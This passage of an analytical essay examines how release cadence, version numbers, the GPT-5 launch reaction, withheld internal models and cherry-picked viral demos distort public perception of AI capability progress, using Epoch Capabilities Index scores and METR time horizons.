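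Safety testing can also delay a finished model. Anthropic postponed some launches because its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models, according to Amodei's essay, quoted in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company's new safety requirements could slow its releases too, as reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026).

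Competition pushes companies to release sooner. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the leading US companies as "rarely more than a few months apart", so a company that waits can lose its lead. He also says Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its lead for the sake of its mission. Rivals sometimes launch on the same day, as on February 5, 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex. The two companies may have been responding to each other, but with a launch every four days, some will fall on the same date by chance.

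Many new models offer existing capabilities at a lower cost, which is real progress but does not raise the frontier. On July 9, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 in three versions, Sol, Terra and Luna, which score 161.1, 158.9 and 156.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. None beat the record of 162.5, and the weaker versions are useful mainly because they are cheaper to run. Twelve days later, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scores 145.2, roughly what the best model in the world scored in early April 2025.

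The influence of marketing is harder to document, because companies seldom give it as a reason. One hint is the gap between a model's announcement and its release. Epoch AI's list of models gives OpenAI's o3 a publication date of December 20, 2024, three days after the release of o1, and a release date of April 16, 2025. People could read about o3 for almost four months before they could use it. OpenAI may have needed that time for testing, but it had no technical need to announce the model so early.

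### Gain per release and releases per year

Release cadence is one of two factors in the rate of progress:

$$\text{points per year} = \text{points per release} \times \text{releases per year}$$

The yearly gain in score equals the number of releases times the average gain per release. A gain of 14 points a year could come from two releases that gain 7 points each or from 28 that gain half a point each. The count can include every release or only those that set a record, as long as the average covers the same releases.

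Readers can work out both factors for record-setting models from Epoch AI's table, which has one series of records for reasoning models and another for models without reasoning training.

| | Non-reasoning records | Reasoning records |
|---|---|---|
| First and last | GPT-4 (March 2023) to GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | o1-mini (September 2024) to Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) |
| Number of models | 10 | 13 |
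| Average time between records | 80 days | 53 days |
| Average gain per record | 1.3 points | 2.2 points |
| Rate from first to last | 5.8 points a year | 14.9 points a year |

Reasoning records came 1.5 times as often, and each one gained 1.7 times as much. Together these make progress about 2.5 times as fast. Someone who counted records would have concluded that progress had sped up by half. (The rates differ a little from Epoch's figures of 6 and 14 points a year because Epoch fits a line through all the records, while the table uses only the first and last.)

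The change in cadence depends heavily on one 352-day gap, during which no model in the table beat GPT-4. Excluding that gap, non-reasoning models set records every 46 days, slightly more often than reasoning models, and each record added 1.4 points, for a total of about 11 points a year. The later speed-up then comes entirely from larger gains per record.

Both starting points skew the measured growth. GPT-4 was about three points above the trend line that Epoch fits to non-reasoning models, so growth since then looks slow. Claude 3 Opus, which ended the gap, was nearly three points below the line, so growth measured from its release looks fast. If one model can change whether the release rate appears to have risen or fallen over three years, a month with many releases is weak evidence of a trend.

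### False speed-ups and false stalls

Most releases do not advance the frontier. Of the 230 models in Epoch's table, 207 set no record. Another five set a record only among non-reasoning models, because a reasoning model was already ahead. The remaining 18 led the whole field. Some developers release several sizes of a model at once. On September 18, 2024, Alibaba released six sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, which score between 87 and 119. The record was then 136.6.

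The number of releases also fails to follow the frontier from year to year.

| Period | Models in the table | Frontier at start | Frontier at end | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 62 | 126.2 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | 60 | 142.7 | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| January 1 to August 13, 2026 | 58 | 155.1 | 162.5 | 7.4 |

The 2026 figure amounts to 94 models a year, over 50% more than in 2025. The frontier rose at 12 points a year, about the same rate as before, so the increase in launches in early 2026 did not show that progress had sped up. The counts are rough because the table includes only models with enough benchmark results, so they partly reflect how much testing is done.

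Frequent releases can also make AI seem to have stalled, because they split a large gain into small steps. GPT-5 Pro beat GPT-5 by 0.3 points, and o3-pro beat o3 by less than half a point, differences too small to notice in ordinary use. Yet both were among the seven records that raised the frontier by 12.4 points in the year after o1. If no company had released a model between o1 and GPT-5.2 Pro, that gain would have appeared all at once. It was larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and took half the time.

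Between June 12 and August 13, 2026, companies released 20 of the models in Epoch's table, an average of one every three days, and none of them beat Claude Fable 5. Someone could have mistaken the frequent launches for rapid progress, or the lack of a new record for a stall. But two months without a record was not unusual. After o1, 104 days passed without one, during a period when Epoch's trend line shows steady growth.

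Models then began setting records again. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra topped the index with 166. On November 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch's trend line, extended to that date, gives about 168, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174.

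Fable 5.2 is therefore at the top of the range the trend predicted, and progress in 2026 now looks much faster than it did in August. Part of the excess over the trend's central estimate may come from changes in the scoring, since Epoch had also raised its figure for GPT-6 Astra from 166 to 169. Bogaart and colleagues rightly call Fable 5.2 a single data point, but it is enough to show that the summer lull was not a sign of a plateau.

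### Time at the top

GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* adds that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These frequent changes make the field seem to be moving much faster than it used to.

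The Decoder points out that the figures fit two explanations. GPT-4 may have been so far ahead that rivals needed a year to match it, or competition may have become much fiercer since. Epoch's scores support the first, at least in part. The frontier barely moved while GPT-4 led, and Claude 3 Opus beat it by only 0.3 points. But AI was still advancing quickly behind GPT-4. Anthropic's models improved by 7 points in under eight months, from Claude 2 in July 2023 to Claude 3 Opus.

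The average time a model stays at the top equals the average improvement from one top model to the next, divided by the rate of progress. That time gets shorter if progress speeds up, but also if companies release smaller improvements more often. If two companies take turns beating each other every seven weeks, the lead changes hands equally often whether each new model gains a tenth of a point or five points.

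The leading model can change often without much competition between companies. Epoch's September table also has 17 changes, counting the one that ended GPT-4's run, and in eight of them one OpenAI model replaced another. Between the releases of Claude 3 Opus and Claude Fable 5, an OpenAI model was in first place about 80% of the time. Google held the lead twice, for 16 days in spring 2025 and 23 days that autumn.

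Even so, rivals were often close behind. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 shared first place, with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 tied on 166.

With margins this small, it is often unclear who is leading. Epoch now calculates how likely one model is to be more capable than another, and Bogaart and colleagues give GPT-6 Astra a 72% chance of being better than Claude Opus 5.5. In an earlier Epoch AI table, GPT-5.5 Pro led Claude Fable 5 by 161.3 to 161.0. The September table reversed their order, so one of the 17 changes appears in only one version of the data.

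Which model leads also depends on the subject. At the time of Lee's analysis, GPT-6 Astra had the highest scores overall and in mathematics but was three points behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering.

### Models the public cannot use

Everything so far concerns released models. Several events in 2026 made it common for the best models not to be for sale, which makes launches a much worse guide to AI progress.

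In April, Anthropic announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find software vulnerabilities on its own, and partner organizations were already using it to find and fix them. In June, 21 notable organizations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly total before Mythos, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Mythos is a plausible cause of the increase, though the timing doesn't prove it. That summer, only a small number of trusted organizations could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. Epoch's September table has no score for it. The new capability had probably changed the work of security teams around the world before most people could try the model.

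Users can also lose access to a model. Axios reports that Claude Fable went offline worldwide for nearly three weeks in June under US export controls. This must have felt like a large step back to its users, but for those who could switch to the next-best model, GPT-5.5 Pro, the loss was 0.8 points on the index, or about three weeks of progress at the usual rate. Epoch's frontier did not fall, because it is based on release dates and does not account for withdrawals.

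OpenAI also offered GPT-5.6 Sol only to selected organizations at first, as a preview. A model can therefore have several release dates, because different groups get access at different times.

A constant delay would not distort the rate of progress. If every model reached the public three months after its developer finished it, the public frontier would be three months behind the true one but would rise just as fast. The rate looks wrong only while the delay is changing:

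$$\text{public rate} = \text{true rate} \times (1 - \text{growth of the delay})$$

Here the growth of the delay is how many years it lengthens per year. Suppose the true frontier rises by 14 points a year and the delay before release grows from three months to six over one year. The public sees nine months of progress in twelve, or 10.5 points. If the delay instead shrank from six months to three, the public would see fifteen months of progress, or 17.5 points. If companies stopped releasing better models, the public would see no progress, however fast AI was improving inside those companies.

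Some evidence suggests that the delay is growing. On November 24, Mills reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. Both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, according to more than two dozen sources. People inside and outside the companies were debating whether to keep frontier models for internal use only, or even to stop training new ones.

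The sources are anonymous, and people worried about safety may be more willing to talk to a reporter. "Far more powerful" is also not a measurement. But some of these models' work is public. An unreleased version of Claude produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of other mathematical problems. For at least a few weeks, mathematics journals were a better guide to the most advanced AI capabilities than the list of released products.

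Amodei then confirmed in his essay that Anthropic was holding back the general release of new frontier models until the misuse classifiers improved. The company had also limited its own employees' use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring.

News reports often confused the pause on releases with the delay to pretraining. Johnson describes a six-week delay to a model's public release, but in the essay the six weeks apply to the start of pretraining, and the pause on releases has no end date. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, also opens with the release, although the decision the article then describes is about training.

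A pause on releases stops launches immediately, even if the models inside the company keep improving. A delay to pretraining slows the improvement itself but affects launches only months later, so people who judge progress by launches would notice the slowdown long after it happened, if at all. At 14 points a year, six weeks of progress is about 1.6 points, which is less than the uncertainty in most single scores.

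Some of Anthropic's other measures would be even harder to notice. The company is moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety work, on top of dozens who had already moved, Nolan reports. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on better models. Amodei wants a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, for significantly more powerful models.

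In September, Amodei first called for slower development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which predicted that "progress will still seem fast". A waiting period of this kind could make that prediction come true, because it delays work on the next model without changing the release date of the current one. Customers would keep seeing launches at the usual pace for months.

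## What a new version number says about a model

Within one product line, a version number usually shows which model is newer, but it is a poor guide to how much better the newer model is. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, steps up to a whole number have added anywhere from half a point to 12 points, and one model gained about 4 points with no change of name. The numbers are easy to misread because a move from 4 to 5 sounds like a much bigger advance than a move from 5 to 5.1. The best-known misreading came in August 2025, when GPT-5 turned out to be only somewhat better than the models just before it and much of the press concluded that AI progress was stalling.

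### How companies choose the numbers

No standard defines what an AI model's version number means. Many programmers follow a convention called semantic versioning, in which the first number changes only when an update would break programs written for the old version. That rule concerns compatibility rather than quality, but outsiders can check whether a developer has followed it. Without a similar rule for AI models, they can't check whether a company should have called its new model 5 or 4.6.

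The same version number indicates different levels of capability at different companies. In the September 2026 table from Epoch AI, GPT-4 scores 126.2, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 133.0, Claude Opus 4 143.0, Grok 4 146.9 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro 149.2. These five models span 23 points, almost as much as the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Even within one company, the rest of a model's name can matter more than its version number. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and GPT-5.5 Instant twelve days later. GPT-5.5 scores 158.7, while GPT-5.5 Instant scores 143.6, which is below GPT-5 and about level with o1 from December 2024. That 15-point gap is larger than the frontier's gain in a year. Anthropic numbers its product lines separately, and Claude Fable 5.2 is stronger than Claude Opus 5.5 despite its lower number. Anthropic also sells one model under two names. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and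 Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) calls Fable and Mythos "the same underlying model". Fable has safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for access to Mythos.

Companies rarely explain their version numbers, but their launch posts show how they want customers to read them. OpenAI's launch post *GPT-6 Astra* is headlined "A new generation of intelligence" and points to years of research, heavy investment in training, and test results such as 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of extremely hard math problems. These are good reasons to think the model is strong, but none of them is a threshold that GPT-5.6 missed and GPT-6 met, so OpenAI could have used the same evidence to launch a GPT-5.7.

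A new whole number can also help a company charge more. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis benchmarks* notes that GPT-6 Astra costs two and a half times as much per token (a word or piece of a word) as GPT-5.6 Sol, though OpenAI may be passing on higher running costs. Anthropic, by contrast, described Fable 5.2 as an upgrade, raised the version number by 0.1 and cut the price.

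### Version steps on Epoch's scale

The table below compares changes in version number with score gains in Epoch's September 2026 data. Brackets show 90% intervals, and the gains come from unrounded scores.

| Earlier model | Later model | Months apart | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024: 130.0 (fixed) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024: 134.3 (129.9–138.7) | 4 | +4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 141.8 (139.7–143.1) | Claude Sonnet 4: 142.3 (139.5–143.6) | 3 | +0.5 |
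| Claude Opus 4: 143.0 (140.9–144.5) | Claude Opus 4.5: 150.0 (148.0–152.7) | 6 | +7.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8: 157.7 (155.6–159.8) | Claude Opus 5: 161.6 (158.9–164.7) | 2 | +3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro: 153.1 (151.3–155.1) | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 154.6 (152.5–157.1) | 3 | +1.6 |
| GPT-4: 126.2 (120.8–130.1) | GPT-4.5: 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | 23 | +11.4 |
| GPT-4.5: 137.6 (134.9–139.4) | GPT-5: 150.0 (fixed) | 5 | +12.4 |
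| GPT-5: 150.0 (fixed) | GPT-5.1: 149.6 (148.6–150.8) | 3 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5: 150.0 (fixed) | GPT-5.6 Sol: 161.1 (158.7–164.4) | 11 | +11.1 |

Some of these differences are too small to be meaningful. Epoch uses GPT-5 to set the scale, so GPT-5 has no interval, and all the uncertainty in comparing it with GPT-5.1 is in GPT-5.1's interval. That interval runs from 148.6 to 150.8, which includes GPT-5's score of 150, so there is no evidence that either model is better. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet probably did improve on the June version, but its interval reaches just below the June version's score of 130.

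When both scores are uncertain, the errors combine. If each score could be off by about 2 points and the errors are independent, the difference could be off by

$$\sqrt{2^2 + 2^2} \approx 2.8 \text{ points.}$$

Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.5 points and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 1.6, both less than that. Claude Opus 5 gained 3.9 and is probably better than its predecessor. The gains of 7 points or more are far too large to be noise.

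GPT-5 scored 12.4 points higher than GPT-4.5, but that gap overstates OpenAI's progress between the two launches. GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model and was not OpenAI's most capable model when it came out. The company's o1 had scored 142.7 two months earlier, so OpenAI's best public model improved by 7.3 points between the launches.

Anthropic's Sonnet line is a good test of whether bigger version steps bring bigger gains, because its models came out at nearly regular intervals of about four months.

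| Sonnet step | Change in number | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 3.5 | 0.5 | +10.2 |
| 3.5 to 3.5 (October) | 0 | +4.3 |
| 3.5 (October) to 3.7 | 0.2 | +7.5 |
| 3.7 to 4 | 0.3 | +0.5 |
| 4 to 4.5 | 0.5 | +4.6 |
| 4.5 to 4.6 | 0.1 | +5.2 |
| 4.6 to 5 | 0.4 | +3.7 |

The correlation between the change in version number and the gain is about 0.2, and it becomes slightly negative without the first row. The two steps that reached a whole number brought the two smallest gains. Seven steps are too few to show that whole numbers bring less progress, but the inconspicuous update of October 2024 was a bigger advance than Sonnet 4.

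### GPT-6, Gemini 4 and Fable 5.2

Scores for the models of autumn 2026 are harder to compare with the September table because Epoch AI has since changed how it calculates the index (Barry, 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). The new method gives better-founded uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between two models. Epoch AI also warns that it may revisit the two fixed points of the scale. The difference between a September score and a November one can therefore reflect changes in the index as well as progress.

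The safest comparisons use scores published together. Lee gave GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162 and GPT-6 Astra 166, so the move to a new whole number added 4 points, a third of the gain from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Later, Mantell and Stewart listed GPT-6 Astra at 169 and GPT-6.1 Sol slightly lower, at 168, despite its higher version number.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in the same list, 9 points above Gemini 3.8 Flash from early September. That gap overstates the improvement between versions, because Flash is Google's line of faster, cheaper models.

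Claude Fable 5.2 then scored 174 in November. If Fable 5.1's score was still 166, as in October, Fable 5.2 gained 8 points over it, twice GPT-6 Astra's gain over GPT-5.6 Sol. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra alongside Fable 5.2 at the top of the index, so GPT-6.2 Astra should score at least 169, GPT-6 Astra's score.

The newest scores need extra caution. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, points to a problem that follows from the logistic curve. Solved for capability, the curve gives

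$$C = D + \frac{1}{a}\ln\frac{s}{1-s},$$

where $s$ is the score on a benchmark with difficulty $D$ and slope $a$. A score of 100% implies infinite capability, so perfect scores have to count as something slightly lower. With a slope of 0.2, treating a perfect score as 99% implies a capability 23 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99.9% implies 34.5. The index combines many benchmarks, so the choice matters much less than this for a final score, but it matters most for models that have begun to get everything right.

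Scores on other indexes also depend on how capability is measured. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) scored GPT-6 Astra 6 points above GPT-5.6 Sol on its Intelligence Index. In an earlier analysis by the same firm, summarized by OODA Loop, the two models performed similarly. The most likely explanation is that the index changed between the two analyses.

A single score also doesn't show which users benefit. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but clearly better on very hard, long or complex tasks. A user with everyday questions could reasonably think "5.2" described a small update, but an engineer working on a huge software migration would disagree.

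### What OpenAI promised for GPT-5

In February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 would be "similar" to the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Tangermann's *Evidence Grows That GPT-5 Is a Bit of a Dud*. Closer to the launch, he compared GPT-4 to a student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. Calcalist's *AI plateau?* (2025) reports that OpenAI also promised better writing, programming and health advice, and far fewer invented facts.

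GPT-4 set a high standard for its successor. ChatGPT had launched in late 2022 on GPT-3.5, and users who moved to GPT-4 the next March saw a striking improvement within four months. GPT-4 is about 13 points above the earliest version of GPT-3.5 in the table on Epoch's scale. The public had seen a large jump in a single release with a new whole version number, and Altman had promised another.

### The launch in August 2025

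OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7 and presented it on a livestream as a significant step toward artificial general intelligence. The name covered several models, including one that answered quickly, one that reasoned at length, and one, for the most expensive subscription, that reasoned even longer. A router chose which model handled each request, and it malfunctioned on the first day. Many people probably judged GPT-5 by answers from its weakest version without knowing it.

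Users soon found errors in GPT-5's answers. It counted three *b*'s in "blueberry", which has two. Given a picture of a five-legged zebra, it answered that the fifth leg was an optical illusion and that zebras have four. Screenshots of such mistakes spread quickly because anyone could see what was wrong.

Many users were angrier that OpenAI had removed GPT-4o, o3 and its other older models from ChatGPT without warning. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes two kinds of loss. Some people had built their work around a particular model and suspected that the router was now sending their questions to a cheaper one. Others missed GPT-4o's personality. One Reddit user, whose post drew 10,000 upvotes, said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression.

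OpenAI backed down within days. On Sunday, Altman said that GPT-4o would return, that paying users would be able to use the reasoning model far more, and that ChatGPT would show which model was answering. Subscribers had GPT-4o back by Tuesday. OpenAI also made GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier" after complaints about its formal tone.

Calcalist took GPT-4o's return as a sign of trouble for the whole technology, because OpenAI had needed to bring back a model "more than two years old". GPT-4o was actually 15 months old. The writer may well have confused it with GPT-4, which was more than two years old, because both names contain a 4. In any case, GPT-4o's return is weak evidence about capability, since users wanted it back largely for its manner.

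### The verdicts

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of large language models, called GPT-5 "disappointing" and its launch "chaotic". He considered it just the latest incremental advance, from a company that had led people to expect miracles. In the Financial Times, he described GPT-5 as the central symbol of the attempt to reach general intelligence by scaling, or using more computing power and data, and argued that if GPT-5 had failed, the approach had too.

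Marcus also proposed a cause. Researchers had trained their own model to reason step by step and found that its reasoning collapsed on problems unlike those in its training data. Marcus argued that every attempt at a "GPT-5 level" model would keep falling short for this reason.

Other judgments were milder and mostly compared GPT-5 with existing models. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, found the improvements "much more marginal than I thought". The developer Kieran Klassen thought it was very good but seemed like something from a year earlier. Simon Willison, a software engineer who writes about AI, saw no dramatic departure from earlier models but said that GPT-5 rarely made mistakes. Sayash Kapoor's team at Princeton found that other models mostly outperformed it, though one benchmark cost $30 to run with GPT-5 and $400 with Claude Opus 4.1.

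Several publications generalized from these reactions to the whole field. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* collects their headlines. New Scientist wrote that GPT-5's modest gains suggested AI progress was slowing down, the New Yorker asked what would happen if AI did not get much better, and the Financial Times asked whether AI was "hitting a wall".

The idea spread to Washington. Two days after the launch, David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, wrote that "the Doomer narratives were wrong" and that the leading models were clustering at similar levels. The AI safety advocate Dave Kasten reported that people who barely used AI were asking what would happen now that GPT-5 had failed. Obsolete suggests that this mood affected policy and notes that President Trump soon allowed Nvidia to sell H20 chips to China. Mowshowitz, in *GPT-5*, doubts the connection, because the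 administration had been moving toward wider chip sales for months.

### The replies

The main reply was that critics had compared GPT-5 with the wrong models. They compared GPT-4 with GPT-3, which was 34 months older, but compared GPT-5 with rivals that were only weeks or months old. GPT-5 was a very large advance over GPT-4. Obsolete points out that on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real programming work, GPT-4 Turbo from late 2023 solved 2.8% of the problems and GPT-5 solved 65%. GPT-5 could also take in 12 times as much text at once as GPT-4, at about a tenth of the price per token.

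Alex Wilkins, who wrote the New Scientist article, had based the claim of a smaller leap on two older tests. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 44% for GPT-3 to 86% for GPT-4 and then by only a few points. Scores on HumanEval, a coding test, rose from 0% to 67% and then to 93.4% for GPT-5. Wilkins's numbers were right, but no model could have repeated the earlier gains, because after GPT-4 only 14 points were left to gain on MMLU and 33 on HumanEval. On HumanEval, GPT-5 cut the failure rate from 33% to 6.6%, a reduction of four fifths.

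Epoch AI compared the two generations on tests that had been hard for the earlier model in each pair, and found large gains both times. These gains are weaker evidence than they seem, because choosing tests on which the old model did badly leaves plenty of room for improvement and makes a large gain likely. Epoch acknowledged that the comparison was subjective.

METR's time horizon is better suited to the question because it has no ceiling at 100%. It rose from 9 seconds for GPT-3 to about 5 minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. Epoch puts the two increases at 36-fold and 25-fold. The second looks smaller until it is divided by the time each took:

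| Step | Increase | Doublings | Months | Months per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 to GPT-4 | 36× | 5.2 | 34 | 6.6 |
| GPT-4 to GPT-5 | 25× | 4.6 | 29 | 6.2 |

Per month, progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was slightly faster. Obsolete argued against the claim that progress had stalled, but it was wrong to concede that these figures suggested a relative slowdown, because it ignored the different lengths of time between versions.

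### What o1 and o3 had already delivered

GPT-5 was a large advance on GPT-4, but it felt small because OpenAI had already released most of the improvement under other names. On Epoch's scale, GPT-5 is 23.8 points above GPT-4. OpenAI had released o1, which is 16.5 points above GPT-4, by December 2024, and o3, which is 20.9 points above, by April 2025. GPT-5 added only about an eighth of the total gain, even though its name suggested that it was the next model after GPT-4 and GPT-4.5.

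Obsolete argues that o3, the reasoning model OpenAI announced in December 2024, would have seemed more worthy of the name GPT-5. Mowshowitz quotes another commentator making the same point and blames the name GPT-5 for raising expectations. If OpenAI had used that name for o3, the public would have seen a "GPT-5" that scored almost 21 points higher than GPT-4, followed four months later by a "GPT-5.1" that scored another 3 points higher. The headlines would probably have been different, even though the models and their dates would have been the same.

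The last small step, from o3 to GPT-5, was also close to normal for the time it took. METR's time horizon rose by about half in less than four months, from 1 hour 32 minutes for o3 to 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. At that pace it would double every 6.5 months, slightly faster than METR's original estimate of seven months but slower than the pace of other 2025 releases. GPT-5 looked weak partly because o3 had been ahead of the trend. On the Epoch index, o3 was 1.3 points above the trend line and GPT-5 was almost exactly on it, though some agreement is expected because Epoch included both models when it fitted the line.

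GPT-5 is also hard to treat as the decisive test of scaling. Altman said that OpenAI could have made another giant model but lacked the chips to serve everyone who would want it, so it aimed for a smart model that was cheap to run. That explanation is convenient for a company whose launch disappointed, but it fits Kapoor's finding about cost. A model built to be cheap gives little evidence of what a much larger one could do.

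### What happened next

Scores rose after GPT-5, although for the first three months progress seemed to have stalled. OpenAI's next numbered release, GPT-5.1, arrived on November 13 and scored no higher than GPT-5. Five days later, Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 153.1, and in December OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 153.3. By the following July, GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.1 points above GPT-5. That gain was nearly as large as the one from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5 and took less than half the time.

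METR's measurements also contradicted the critics. On the longer set of tasks METR introduced in January 2026, GPT-5's time horizon is roughly three and a half hours, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes on the old set. Claude Opus 4.6, released six months after GPT-5, reached about 12 hours on the new set, more than three times as long. That estimate was very uncertain, and the bottom of its range, 5.3 hours, is only about one and a half times GPT-5's figure.

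Later results also count against Marcus's explanation. If step-by-step reasoning failed whenever a problem differed from the training data, reasoning models should not be able to solve problems that nobody had solved before. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in the physics of black holes during testing, and AI systems have since proved many open mathematical conjectures. Reasoning models still make odd mistakes, and Hong found that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its own employees. But these limits on what AI can do in November 2026 do not show that progress had stopped in August 2025.

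The critics were right that OpenAI botched the launch, that GPT-5 was only modestly better than o3, and that Altman had encouraged people to expect more. Many users who called it incremental were describing their own experience accurately. The mistake was to conclude from one small improvement that improvements were getting smaller. Supporting that conclusion would have required comparing GPT-5's improvement with earlier ones over the same length of time.

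Altman's promise of a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 nearly came true on METR's measure, with a 25-fold gain compared with 36-fold for the earlier leap. The promise still misled people, because most of that gain was already available to them by launch day. Obsolete predicted that no company would manage another "GPT-4 moment" until AI could automate AI research, since rivals now release improvements almost as soon as they have them. So far that has held for public models. Since GPT-5, no new record-holder has beaten the previous one by more than about 5 points, including GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's first model since then with a new whole number.

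## Viral demonstrations and viral failures

GPT-5's miscount of the letters in "blueberry" was one of the many millions of answers ChatGPT gave that week, and people shared it because it was absurd. Most viral AI content is similarly extreme. A genuine clip shows that a system succeeded or failed at something once, but AI progress consists largely of changes in how often systems succeed. Clips of successes and failures can both keep circulating while systems go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding.

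### The arithmetic of selection

A company demonstrating an AI system can film many attempts and publish the best one. Users get mostly ordinary answers but tend to share the most impressive or the silliest. Social media platforms then promote the posts that get the strongest reactions, so the public sees little of how the systems typically perform.

If a system succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

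$$1-(1-p)^n$$

A system that succeeds 2% of the time has about an 87% chance ($1-0.98^{100}$) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, so its maker can probably get a flawless video of a task the system nearly always fails. Embarrassing failures are also easy to find when a system is heavily used. A chatbot with a 1% error rate makes about 10,000 errors in a million uses, and the worst few are enough to make it look incapable.

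| Success rate | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts | Expected failures in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 999,000 |
| 2% | 87% | 980,000 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 500,000 |
| 99% | almost 100% | 10,000 |
| 99.99% | almost 100% | 100 |

A system that succeeds at a task anywhere from 2% to 99.99% of the time can produce both amazing clips and ridiculous ones. It could therefore improve from useless to highly reliable without either kind of clip disappearing.

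Growing use can also hide progress. If a chatbot's error rate falls to a tenth of what it was while its use grows tenfold, the number of errors stays the same. OpenAI says more than 150 million people use ChatGPT's voice and dictation features each week. If each asked one question a week, an error rate of one in 10,000 would still produce 15,000 weekly mistakes.

In an October 2025 interview, Andrej Karpathy, a cofounder of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, called the work that demonstrations leave out a "march of nines" (quoted in the forum thread *It will take a decade to work through the issues with agents*, posted by ctoth). He said a demo that works 90% of the time is the first nine, and that each further nine, to 99%, 99.9% and so on, takes about as much work again. A video of a successful run looks the same at every level of reliability. Fortune (2025) reported that Karpathy named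 public demos among the things that give people an inflated sense of what AI can do.

A clip is most informative when it shows something no system had done before, because the success rate must have risen above zero. This holds only if the system actually did what the clip appears to show.

### Google's Gemini video and the Devin demonstration

In December 2023, Google published a video in which its new model Gemini seemed to respond to speech and moving images in real time. The video had 1.6 million views on YouTube when the BBC published *Google admits AI viral video was edited to look better*. The video's description disclosed that Google had sped up the responses, but not that Gemini had never responded to speech or video. A Google spokesperson, quoted by Android Authority, said the company had used typed prompts and still frames from the footage.

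Google had explained the method in a blog post published at the same time, and one of its vice presidents insisted that the video "is completely real", as Robison (2023) reported in *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*. That is a fair description of the answers, which Gemini did produce, but the live conversation never took place. Four months later, according to Gizmodo's *Google's Gemini Demo*, the product was still nowhere close to what the video had shown.

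Google later built the capability shown in the 2023 video. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* notes that Google's Gemini Live offered continuous conversation with a camera by July 2026. Someone who had believed the video would have seen nothing new in this. An exaggerated demonstration makes AI look too capable at first and can later hide real progress.

The startup Cognition drew similar attention in March 2024 with Devin, which it called the first AI software engineer. Wu (2024), in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*, wrote that Devin could do real jobs on the freelancing site Upwork, and included a video of one. Software engineer Carl Brown criticized the video the next month. The client had asked for setup instructions rather than code, and Devin appeared to be fixing bugs in files it had written itself. "All of this stuff makes it look like Devin did a bunch of work,"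 Brown said, as quoted in Futurism's *Blame Devin*.

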